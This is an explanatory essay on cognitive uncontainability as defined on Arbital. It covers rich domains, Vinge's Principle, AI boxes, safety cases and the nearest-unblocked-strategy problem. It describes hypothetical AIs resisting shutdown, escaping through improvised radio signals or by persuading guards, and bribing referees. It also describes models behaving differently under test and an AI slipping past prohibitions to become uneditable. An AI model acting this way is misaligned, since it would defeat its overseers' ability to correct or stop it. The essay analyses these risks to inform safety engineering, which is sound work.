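# Why it matters for safety whether an AI agent is cognitively uncontainable in the real world

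## What it means for an agent to be uncontainable, and in which domain

An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach goals, is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold in mind everything it might do. The concept comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make capable AI systems do what people intend. It matters most to an agent's overseers, the people who approve, watch, correct or stop it, because much of their work is thinking ahead about what the agent could try.

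Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea of a cognitively uncontainable agent in July 2015 on the wiki Arbital. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the project ended in 2017, and the team behind the forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move the public pages there. The pages on agents are short, and a few are little more than notes. They also depend on one another, so understanding "uncontainable" requires knowing what Arbital meant by a domain, a rich domain and Vinge's Principle.

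### The novice and the chess program

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) defines uncontainability relative to an observer and a domain (for now, roughly a field of action). An agent is uncontainable in a domain, relative to some people, when they cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds and cannot sharply predict what it can and can't do there.

Being unable to list an agent's options is a separate failure from being unable to put firm bounds on what it can do. Nobody can list all the ways a chess endgame might go, yet any player knows that a lone king cannot give checkmate. People can still rely on a bound like that when there are too many options to list. Yudkowsky's definition of uncontainability applies when people have neither the list nor the bounds.

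His main example is a human novice playing one of the strongest chess programs. On the board, the program is uncontainable to the novice because the novice cannot list all its options, which include long plans as well as single moves. With a rule book, the novice could write down White's 20 legal first moves, but not the plans, such as playing a quiet pawn move that will decide the game fifteen moves later. The novice also cannot tell whether the program can win a knight from the present position.

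When the domain is the whole room rather than the chessboard, the same novice knows that the same program will only output chess moves and won't knock over the board. The novice can therefore leave it running overnight.

The larger domain doesn't make the program harder to contain, because widening the observer's view doesn't change the program's own options. To be uncontainable in the wider world, an agent must be able to use what is available there.

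### Domains, realistic and real

Arbital's *Real-world domain* defines a domain as a class of problems that an AI program can be aimed at, each with its own ways of acting. A Go program wins by outputting good Go moves, and a driving program gets a car to its destination by turning, accelerating and braking. The real-world domain contains all of reality, so it includes every other domain and allows any action that works. For example, a chess player who makes funny faces to distract the opponent is playing in the real-world domain.

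A domain can be messy and difficult without being the real-world domain. Arbital's example is a robot car that has to compute its actions in real time from imperfect sensors, while a deer may wander across the road and sometimes a tire blows out. Arbital calls such a domain "realistic", but the car responds to all these events with only steering and acceleration. An engineer may not know how it will handle a deer in fog but still know that it will steer, brake or speed up. If the robotic driver instead started running a hedge fund and used the earnings to hire a human to drive the car, it would be using an option that exists only in the real-world domain.

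Containment is much harder in some domains than in others, and Arbital calls the hard ones "rich". A page of notes on the Alignment Forum gives two conditions for richness, both relative to our own intelligence. First, the space of options must be too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies. Second, the domain's known mechanics must not make it easy to rule out, with certainty, that some event will occur or that an agent could reach some goal. The notes describe a spectrum from "logical" tic-tac-toe, through logical chess and Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the Internet, to the real world.

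Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, imagines "logical chess" as a universe that has shrunk to a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the board when they aren't looking. He counts real-world chess as a rich domain and logical chess as a narrow one.

Logical chess meets one of the two conditions for richness, because it has far too many lines of play for anyone to search. It fails the other, because its rules are completely known and exclude a great deal. For example, no bishop ever leaves its colour, and no pawn ever moves backwards. The novice still cannot contain the program on the board, so an agent can be uncontainable in a domain that is not rich if the observer is weak enough.

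Arbital's definitions of "rich" are inconsistent. *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if adding more computing power keeps turning up solutions better than the current best. Logical chess would presumably count as rich by that test. The two-condition definition is more useful to overseers because they need to know which outcomes the rules allow them to exclude.

Logical tic-tac-toe is a narrow domain by either test. A person who knows the basic strategies can play it perfectly, so even a far more intelligent opponent can only draw. The same observation appears on the LessWrong page about strong uncontainability (a stronger form, in which the agent uses facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise that its plan works even if they saw it). Every agent is containable at logical tic-tac-toe, so no agent is uncontainable in every domain, and a claim that an agent is uncontainable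 is incomplete unless it names the domain.

### Vinge's Principle

An agent usually becomes uncontainable because it is better than its observers at something. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces his account of the rejection letter, in which the editor John Campbell told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't write down what a much cleverer character would think of without thinking of it first.

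Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. For example, a person who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Hardly anyone plays that well, so hardly anyone can make those predictions. Even Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves unaided when they made it a better player than themselves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives essentially the same argument for superintelligent systems, as a proof by contradiction.

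The argument is a good one, but it shows only that prediction must fail somewhere, not how often. A decent club player will guess many of Deep Blue's moves, especially when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece, and Yampolskiy likewise allows that forecasts can do better than chance. People may also be surer of the result than of the moves, which Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty.

A reader on Arbital raised a different objection: couldn't a person work through Deep Blue's computations on paper and so get every move right? In principle, yes. Arbital's wording covers the case, since it speaks of prediction without machine aid, and the reader conceded that the calculation would take an unfeasible amount of time. A person who did it would be running the program by hand. That is no help to an overseer who has to decide before the agent acts. (An overseer with a second copy of the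 program is better off, at least in a game, where a trial run does no harm.)

Vinge's Principle concerns the move an agent will make, while uncontainability concerns everything it could do, so getting from one to the other takes another step. Arbital says that superhuman performance in a rich domain "strongly implies" uncontainability. One possible argument is that if people could list all the options and judge correctly which was best, they would do as well as the agent. When the agent does better, people either never thought of its option or misjudged what the agent could achieve with it. Yudkowsky's definition mentions both kinds of failure, but they call for different remedies. An overseer who has misjudged a known option needs better evaluation, not a longer list of options.

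An agent can surprise its overseers without being cleverer than they are. Yudkowsky describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall, but works in a rich domain and searches a part of the search space that humans have difficulty handling. For example, a program that tries a million ugly designs for a metal bracket might find one that no engineer would have drawn, though any engineer could outthink it on every other subject. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

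This second source of uncontainability extends the concept beyond extremely powerful agents to those that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. One commenter on Arbital complained that its pages slide between these two sorts of agent. The complaint may be fair to the pages as a whole, but it matters little here because the definition fits both. Even if overseers are confident that they are smarter than their system, that doesn't show they can contain it.

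### Unpredictable, uncontainable, out of the box

An agent can be unpredictable without being cognitively uncontainable. Nobody can predict the next flip of a coin-flipping machine, but the machine is containable because anybody can list everything it might do, and an overseer can prepare for both heads and tails. Yampolskiy nonetheless treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for unpredictability, which he defines as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives.

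An observer can also predict an agent's next action without knowing its options. A novice may correctly predict that the chess program will recapture a queen and still have no idea what the program could do with the position afterwards. The coin's observer, by contrast, knows the few possible outcomes but not which one will occur.

The word "containment" is also confusing because in AI safety it often means physical containment, which limits what a system can reach by isolating the computer it runs on or restricting its channels to the outside. Alignment writers call this an AI box. A chess program on a laptop with no network connection is physically contained, but it is still cognitively uncontainable in chess for a novice, who is baffled by its play. A simple computer worm may have spread to thousands of machines and still be cognitively containable, because an analyst who has read its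 code can say everything it will try.

Physical containment depends to some extent on cognitive containment, because whoever builds a box has to anticipate the ways out of it. Arbital suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might talk its way out of an AI box despite restricted communication channels. A builder who has thought only about cables and firewalls will have overlooked the possibility that the AI persuades its guard to release it.

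### An advanced agent property

Yudkowsky classes cognitive uncontainability as an "advanced agent property". "Advanced" has no neat definition on Arbital and refers loosely to AI that people need to take seriously. The individual properties are more useful than the general term, because each is an ability that makes a particular alignment problem real once an AI has it.

The standard example is an AI preventing people from pressing its off-switch. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, says that people probably needn't worry about this until the AI knows that it has an off-switch and that pressing it would stop the AI from achieving its other goals. Arbital traces this problem, which chess programs never posed, to two abilities: "big-picture strategic awareness", which includes knowing that one runs on hardware that somebody can switch off, and choosing actions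 for their consequences across many domains. Arbital also warns against waiting until an AI acquires the relevant abilities to start thinking about the problem, because developers may need to have solved it by then.

Arbital distinguishes advanced agent properties whose threshold depends on human ability from those whose threshold does not, such as strategic awareness and self-improvement. Cognitive uncontainability is in the first group, along with strong uncontainability, realistic modelling of human psychology and general superintelligence. Acting in the real-world domain is a separate advanced agent property, which Arbital expects to follow from a general ability to learn new domains. Calling an agent uncontainable in the real world therefore means that it can draw on real-world options and that people cannot keep track of them.

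The summary of the 2015 page calls that combination "one of the most critical advanced agent properties", but the body of the page doesn't argue for the claim. It only discusses Deep Blue, tic-tac-toe and an air conditioner that would have puzzled people in the eleventh century. The longer list of properties doesn't supply the argument either. For the off-switch, it names both the abilities and the trouble they cause, whereas its entries on uncontainability describe what people would fail to imagine and say little about what would go wrong as a result. The nearest thing to a reason is in the list's introduction, which includes devising real-world strategies that people did not foresee among the abilities that might make an AI powerful enough for special safety measures to become relevant. Yudkowsky asserted that the property is critical, but readers have to assemble the argument from the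 neighbouring pages.

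## The argument that the real world is the domain that counts

Put together from Arbital's pages, and kept close to Yudkowsky's own terms, the argument for his claim runs as follows:

1. Almost all real-world problems lie in rich domains, or may do for all we know, because most things in the world affect many other things.
2. In a rich domain, a capable agent considers options, or whole classes of options, that people did not think of.
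3. Every game and every computer sits inside the real world.
4. An agent that can reason about the world around its task can therefore look for options there, so a safe record inside the task tells overseers little about what the agent can do.

The claim about richness comes from Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, which uses "entangled" to mean connected by ordinary cause and effect, not quantum entanglement. Yudkowsky gives the reminder about games and computers right after describing tic-tac-toe as a game in which people can contain any opponent. If the argument is sound, overseers who can contain an agent in chess or driving still have to ask whether they can contain it in the real world.

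### The same game on paper and across a table

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a computer to count every possible game. A program described in *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* found 255,168 games, of which the first player wins 131,184, the second player wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws. Nobody needs to memorise them all, because many games pass through the same positions and many positions are rotations or reflections of one another. *Visualizing Tic-tac-toe* removes these duplicates and counts only 765 positions. At 45 diagrams a page, they fit into a 17-page booklet with the best reply printed beside each position. Most people manage without the booklet by following a few rules, such as answering a centre opening with a corner and watching for two threats at once.

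No such booklet could exist for chess. *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* puts the number of possible games at about 10<sup>120</sup>, or nearer 10<sup>40</sup> excluding obvious blunders. But these counts all cover the logical games, which consist only of legal moves.

A tic-tac-toe player who meets an opponent in person can also chat while the opponent is thinking, pay the opponent to lose, or alter the score sheet afterwards. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that cannot beat a competent human on the grid turns some transistors into a radio, escapes onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. These actions are not part of any of the 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, so a person who has learned every game has still learned nothing about the bystander.

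The tic-tac-toe program itself had a much milder accident of this kind. Its author had put it online, where it was supposed to play perfectly, and a visitor reported beating it several times. The author asked for a screenshot, then discovered that he had uploaded the wrong version while updating the website. The mathematical guarantee that a perfect player never loses was correct, but it did not ensure that the program on the server was a perfect player.

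### Twelve ways to win at chess

Arbital lists twelve things a person could do to win a real game of chess, including the drugging, shooting and piece-switching already mentioned. The player could also annoy the opponent, try to make them forget something, or choose a move that is especially likely to fool them in particular. Other options are to bribe the opponent with candy or a promise to let them win future games, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

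In the longest entry, the player forces badly designed circuits to act as a radio, breaks into a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent on the Internet. That agent then uses molecular nanotechnology to make the universe look just as if the player had won. In the last entry, the player gets whatever winning was meant to achieve in an entirely different way.

These examples vary widely in plausibility, but the argument holds without the nanotechnology. Bribing a referee is enough, because it works through a part of the world that the rules of chess don't describe. The first example, choosing a move to fool a particular opponent, may be the most difficult for an overseer because the move is legal. A referee who checked every move would find nothing wrong, even though the player was acting on human psychology, which Arbital counts as a rich domain in its own right.

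A person wrote the list, so every entry is something a person can imagine. The list shows that the options off the board are many and irregular, but not that an agent would find others nobody had thought of. That claim depends on the premise about search, which is supported by Arbital's picture of a rich problem as a landscape where more computing power keeps finding higher ground. An agent that searches further than people do should then find some options they haven't.

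One exception is a perfectly flat landscape with a single peak that no feasible search can reach. Arbital does not count such a problem as rich, and an advanced agent may do no better on it than a human. A combination lock with a long enough code is like this, since a wrong code gives no hint of the right one and all anyone can do is keep trying. But a real lock has an owner, who may have written the code on paper and left it in a drawer. Problems that are flat in isolation often stop being flat once people are involved, which gives some support to the "almost all" in the claim about richness.

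### What an agent needs before the wider options open to it

Every computer sits inside the real world, even a pocket calculator, so that fact alone can't make a computer uncontainable. The argument also depends on the two abilities that, as discussed earlier, make an off-switch a problem, which are knowing about the larger world and planning across domains.

According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, the agent would have to understand that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers have beliefs and goals it can model, and that the complicated world beyond them can matter to its own goals. An agent might gain this knowledge because its programmers taught it, because it was general enough to learn it unaided, or because it could improve itself enough to become that general.

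Knowledge of the world is of little use to an agent that can't plan with it. Arbital compares narrow AIs to a bee, which can make a hive, and a beaver, which can make a dam. Neither can look at the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. An agent that plans across domains starts with the result it wants, Z, and works backwards to a Y that would cause Z, an X that would cause Y, and so on, even if each belongs to a different field.

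In one of Arbital's examples, an AI escapes from its computer by reading and writing memory in a pattern that imitates a cellphone signal. To think of this, it would have to know that its memory accesses can imitate phone signals, that phones connect to the Internet, and that the Internet gives access to spare computing power. It would also have to know that others will try to stop it if they notice.

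Arbital points out that an agent could understand the big picture roughly, but well enough to have a reason to avoid shutdown, before it knew anything about phones or network security. Its overseers might then have some time in which the agent had the motive to avoid shutdown but not yet the skill. They shouldn't count on this lasting long, because an agent can make up for a missing skill by finding someone who has it. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* observes that an AI that is very bad at handling a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to solve one.

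Arbital's page is now out of date in describing machine learning as nowhere near being able to reason usefully about the big picture, even if people tried to explain it. Language models learn from text that is full of computers, programmers and off-switches, and some have since acted well outside the tasks they were set. Blind search can also find some real-world options without any awareness of the big picture, as when an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit produced a radio.

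How far a safe record can be trusted also depends on these abilities. Suppose a program has played a million games of chess without once interfering with its opponent. A standard statistical rule says that if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*, or three in a million here. But the rule assumes that the next game resembles the previous ones. That assumption is reasonable for a program that represents only the board, but not for an agent that has since learned that referees exist and can be bribed, because it can now consider actions that it could not have considered during those million games.

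### The one-in-three claim

"Almost all" is vague, and so is the allowance that a domain might be rich for all we know. Arbital therefore offers an operational version of the claim, that for every superintelligence with "options more complicated than those of a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle", people should put the probability that it is cognitively uncontainable at 1/3 or more.

In alignment, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the usual axiom system for mathematics. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at its design through a dialogue. Alice thinks an oracle would be safe, and Bob keeps finding ways it might still affect the world. Alice seals it in a chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about humans and limits its answers to a few bits. When she proposes asking it which of two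 policies is better, Bob replies that the answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

In the end Alice settles for a machine that submits proofs of theorems chosen in advance to a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless to him, because in his field the hard part is thinking up the theorems.

The policy question and the verifier can both yield a single bit, so "more complicated" has to refer to how people will use the bit and whether the AI can fake it. The verifier accepts only valid proofs, so the AI can withhold a proof but can't lie about having one. People intend to act on the answer to the policy question, but nothing checks it. Arbital's threshold is therefore very low, and nearly any superintelligence that somebody would bother to build is above it.

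Arbital gives no calculation for the 1/3. One could try to estimate it by counting how often people thought they had closed off every option and turned out to be wrong, but Arbital doesn't offer such a count. Alice is wrong several times in a row, which is suggestive, but the dialogue is scripted, so Bob's objections only have to satisfy its author. The number is best read as a stipulation that makes a loose claim specific enough to dispute.

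Arbital's stipulation is modest in one way. If almost all real domains are rich, and superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, one would expect a figure well above 1/3. Someone who was 60% confident that a given superintelligence was containable could accept Arbital's claim without changing their mind.

The word "every" makes this claim demanding. If it is true, no one should be more than two-thirds confident that people can contain a superintelligence unless its builders have limited it as severely as Alice did. A design only slightly more useful than her theorem-prover has the same minimum probability of being uncontainable, 1/3, as one with a bank account and a laboratory. It would be more natural for the probability to rise gradually as the AI's options widen, and nothing in the dialogue explains why it should jump to 1/3 as soon as the limits are looser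 than Alice's.

The claim also has consequences for groups of systems, but these depend on whether the systems' chances of being uncontainable are independent. If ten superintelligences each had exactly a 1/3 chance of being uncontainable, and the chances were independent, the probability that people could contain all ten would be (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or under 2%. But the chances probably aren't independent, because much of the doubt is about things the ten cases share, such as how easily people can be manipulated or whether physics holds any surprises. If all the doubt were shared, the probability of being able to contain all ten would stay at two-thirds.

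How much the exact figure matters depends on how overseers want to use it. Someone who put the chance at 5% would still have good reason to prepare for an uncontainable agent, because a mistake could do great harm. The figure matters much more to a builder who wants to make narrow options the main safeguard. A 1/3 chance of being wrong rules that plan out, but a one-in-a-million chance might not. Arbital's assertion is unlikely to persuade anyone who believes the chance is one in a million that it is actually 1/3.

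### Influence that nobody can use

The argument is weakest where it moves from entanglement to options. Yudkowsky illustrates entanglement with a pebble thrown on Earth, which exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon. Arbital's notes concede that this pull seems "not usefully controllable", because an AI couldn't isolate any effect of it. An influence gives an agent an option only if the agent can predict what the influence will do and choose it for that reason.

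Arbital's central example of how much an agent might do with a limited connection to the world is Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*. Humanity, which plays the part of the AI, has an average IQ of 140 and receives a message from outside its universe through flickering stars, at one bit a second. The senders play the part of the overseers. The first frame contains 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. After three frames, physicists have worked out a good part of the senders' physics. Much later, people persuade the senders to give them Internet access. They then read the senders' scientific papers and trick somebody into mixing vials that assemble into nanomachines. For the senders, who think far more slowly, all of this happens in three days.

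The story also contains the remark that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, wrote a long reply. The gravitational force between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal concludes that deduction requires suitable observations and often special equipment, and that no amount of intelligence can replace them.

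The physics in this reply is convincing, but it counts for less against the argument about containment, as titotal partly concedes by saying that no real AI would be anywhere near so short of data. Even in the story, the humans win only after the senders have let them onto the network, where they are no longer limited to studying pixels and can read the results of other people's experiments and send instructions to laboratories.

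Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe a different limit. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every two days, measuring a thousand times as precisely extends reliable forecasts by only six days. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

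Most of the entries on the chess list don't require precise, long-term control. Suppose an agent offers bribes to ten referees, each of whom independently has a 20% chance of accepting. The agent can't predict what any one referee will do, but there is an 89% chance that at least one will accept. Chaos does little to stop a plan like this, which needs only one success in ten attempts, unless a referee who refuses reports the bribe. It would defeat a plan that depended on a particular person's mood months later.

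The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues more broadly that many problems have no shortcut for intelligence to find, and that luck or a small asymmetry can let an ordinary human beat a much cleverer machine. Arbital's corresponding example is a superhuman Go player who might beat the best human despite giving away two stones. Both are surely right for some size of handicap, but an overseer can't learn from either example how large a handicap is enough.

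Known physical laws give a firmer basis for ruling out what an AI could do. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a superintelligence would very likely not overturn them. They rule out building a perpetual motion machine, but they don't rule out bribing someone.

These objections suggest that gravity is the wrong example to support the premise about richness. Gravity connects everything to everything else, but an agent can use almost none of those connections. People and computer networks are different because they respond to small, easily sent signals with large effects, and most of the networks were built to do so. "Almost all real-world domains are rich" is therefore most believable for tasks that involve people or networked machines, and least believable for a sealed device that touches neither. Most of the work anyone wants from an AI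 agent involves people or networked machines, so the narrower premise still covers most of the cases overseers will meet.

### Being able to do harm

An agent that can use all this richness won't necessarily do harm with it. Most patients couldn't list what their surgeon might do during an operation or describe the limits of her skill, and they are better off because she knows more than they do.

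Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, have drawn this distinction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* separates the premise that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to from the premise that it would want to. A review in Lawfare likewise treats how hard alignment is and how likely a misaligned AI is to succeed as two open questions. Uncontainability affects whether an AI would succeed, but it isn't evidence that the AI has bad goals.

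An agent doesn't need hostile goals to cause trouble, however. Nearly every entry on the chess list is a way of carrying out the instruction to win the game. That instruction is harmless for a program that searches only legal moves, but an agent that can act anywhere in the room could also follow it by drugging the opponent. Whether an instruction leaves room for harm depends on the agent's options, so people who can't keep track of those options can't be sure the instruction is safe. If they forbid drugging by name, the agent can still use whatever method is most like it.

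Arbital concludes from the claim about richness that an AI should pass what it calls the Omni Test, which requires it to stay safe even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. Builders who rely on having found a real domain that is narrow fail this test by definition. The premises support a weaker rule, that an agent's safety shouldn't rest entirely on a guess about what it can't do. Some of these guesses are still very good. For example, a program that has no way to represent a referee won't try to bribe one.

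## What overseers lose when they cannot list an agent's options

Engineers usually make a machine safe by listing the ways it could cause harm and dealing with each one. For a lift, they would list a snapped cable and a door that opens onto an empty shaft, then add a brake to stop the lift falling and a lock to keep the door shut. This works well because a lift doesn't search for new things to do, and past accidents have taught engineers nearly all the ways it can fail. An agent that searches for options may find some that nobody listed. Its overseers then can't anticipate all the harm it might do, so they can't forbid every harmful action in advance.

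### Anticipating harm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is safe, describes the usual order of safety engineering. Engineers first settle what the system is and where people will use it, then identify its hazards, or potential sources of harm, and only then assess the risks and choose controls. The paper finds it unclear which hazardous events to identify for frontier AI. Earlier work concentrated on a few alarming prospects, such as catastrophic misalignment or help with biological weapons, but these are dangerous tendencies and abilities rather than specific events. Engineers need a specific event to design a control, such as an elevator door opening onto an empty shaft when they are designing a lock.

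Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, survey methods for finding the risks of general-purpose AI. A prominent one is threat modelling, which maps out how a particular harm might come about. Another starts from a taxonomy, a ready-made list of risk categories with examples. Some developers also pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Bengio and colleagues want this work to cover uncertain and poorly characterised risks as well as familiar ones, and they warn that many risks may not yet be fully understood or observable. These methods can make a list of risks much longer, but overseers still can't tell from it how much is missing.

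Overseers can sometimes estimate how many options they have missed. Suppose two teams search a program separately for flaws. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%, so a fair guess is that its 30 flaws are 30% of the total, which would be about 100. Together the teams have found 58, leaving roughly 42. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they have the same training, they will tend to find and overlook the same flaws, so the estimate will come out too low. It would be least reliable for the options that matter here, the ones people in general don't think of.

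Tests for dangerous abilities also depend on a list, because somebody has to name an ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, before anyone can write a test for it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. These frameworks typically describe what a company will do if a model reaches a certain threshold of ability. If a framework has no threshold for an ability, a model can gain that ability without triggering a response. Bengio and colleagues add that tests fail to capture the risks of using AI in new domains and for novel tasks, and that models increasingly recognise some tests as tests and behave differently in them.

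Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is more flexible because a red team can adapt its attacks to the system and look for failures that nobody has named. But Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when a team has limited access or resources. They treat unlisted hazards as a gap in current practice and offer no general method for closing it, though they say some mitigations can also reduce unexpected risks. Restricted access is a plausible example, since it can prevent harms that nobody foresaw.

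### Arguing that a system is unable to do harm

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one kind, the inability argument, which claims that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. A control argument accepts that the system has the ability but claims that safeguards will prevent the harm, while a trustworthiness argument claims that people can trust the system not to use the ability. The chess novice who leaves the program running overnight, knowing that it can only output moves, is relying on an inability argument.

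Barrett and colleagues use a template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument has two claims. The first is that the system wouldn't make attackers any better at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards. A developer can test this fairly directly, because security experts know what conventional attacks look like. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Nobody has a list of novel attacks to test, so the developer has to rely on more general evidence, such as the system's poor performance on difficult security problems.

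Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of such an argument. For a small fragment with seven components, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. If the developer were only 95% confident in each, confidence in the whole would fall to about 70%. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. A developer with several separate arguments for the same claim might do better.

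For the claim about novel attacks, 99.3% confidence would leave less than a one-in-a-hundred chance that the system can do something nobody thought of, which would be hard to defend in a rich domain. Barrett and colleagues mention that developers could instead make a weaker claim with more confidence, such as an upper limit on the probability of damage above a certain sum. They also recommend that developers bring in outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws in the argument, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

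An inability argument sometimes doesn't require a list of the agent's options. If every route to some harm requires a particular ability, showing that the system lacks that ability rules out all the routes, including those nobody has imagined. For example, a program that can't output language can't talk a guard into anything, however many ways there are to persuade one. Some developers hope to use this kind of argument to show that a model can't scheme, which means pursuing goals its developers didn't intend while hiding this from them.

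*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that such an argument departs from normal safety engineering, which starts by listing hazards and the pathways to them. The paper treats this as a limitation, which its RobotCorp safety case remedies by breaking the argument down by risk pathway and adding controls. This is a sensible precaution, since the model may turn out to be able to scheme. But people can design a control for a particular pathway only if someone has thought of that pathway, so the fallback reintroduces the list that the original argument avoided.

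### Forbidding one thing at a time

Overseers who have anticipated a harmful action can forbid it. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the agent may then switch to whatever is most like the forbidden action but falls just outside the prohibition. The page's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and make it more powerful, and it begins to consider options it couldn't consider before:

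| What the AI plans | What the programmers then forbid |
| --- | --- |
| Giving people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Giving people cocaine | Cocaine, marijuana and other prohibited drugs |
| Inventing a happiness drug that is on no list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Building a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Paying humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will |
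| Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

The programmers also have to write an exception into the fifth prohibition so that the AI won't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals. After the sixth prohibition, the AI goes back to the landladies' garbage and all seems well. Then it becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, which nobody has forbidden because no drug is involved.

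Suppose the AI expects 90 points of happiness from heroin, 88 from cocaine and 10 from jokes. If the programmers prohibit heroin by subtracting 100 points, its score falls to −10, and the AI switches to cocaine instead of going back to jokes. The penalty changes the score of one option but not the goal that made it attractive.

Arbital describes the same process in general terms. On round *i*, the AI's preferences *U<sub>i</sub>* lead it to its best attainable option, *X<sub>i</sub>*. People dislike *X<sub>i</sub>* and add a penalty *P<sub>i</sub>*, which gives the AI new preferences *U*<sub>*i*+1</sub>. The AI behaves acceptably until its options widen again, then settles on *X*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, which resembles *X<sub>i</sub>* but differs just enough to escape the penalty. Overseers can easily misread the good behavior between rounds, because the AI would behave well whether they had corrected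 its goal or merely forbidden every bad option it could find so far.

The programmers in this example have favorable conditions. They see each plan before the AI carries it out, and until near the end the AI neither deceives them nor stops them from editing it. Arbital concedes that the story might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely, but advises against relying on this.

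### When forbidden options come back

One of Arbital's three preconditions for expecting this problem is that the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or carries out some other search in which an option similar to the blocked one can meet the same criterion. If one way of getting a result is blocked, a similar way may work just as well.

The agent must also be searching a rich domain, where people can't be sure they have described every relevant option similar to the forbidden one. In logical tic-tac-toe, someone who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight does the same job. But if people forbid heroin, they can't check every other chemical, let alone every other way of affecting a brain.

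Finally, the AI must lack an exact specification of what people value in that domain. A chess program has one because the rules define which final positions are wins, so programmers don't have to keep correcting its definition of winning. Arbital contrasts this with an early, incompetent chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well move the queen to the left edge instead.

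People also do this when they expect no penalty for obeying the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit. For example, if a government bans a recreational drug by its chemical formula, manufacturers have an incentive to sell a slightly different molecule with much the same effect, even though they know what the legislators meant.

Telling an AI to make people happy without doing anything horrible is less simple than it may seem because, as Arbital argues, short words can stand for very complicated things. The set of poisonous molecules, for example, has no simple boundary, and a chemist couldn't convey it with a handful of examples. The set of horrible actions is probably even harder to specify.

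A system that learns might be able to work out the general rule from examples. A child who is told off for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. This is a good reason to think prohibitions needn't always fail as stupidly as they do in the story. But the examples may fit more than one rule. The programmers noticed every action they forbid, so "don't do harm" and "don't do harm that the programmers will notice" fit the examples equally well. More examples of the same kind won't settle which rule the system has learned.

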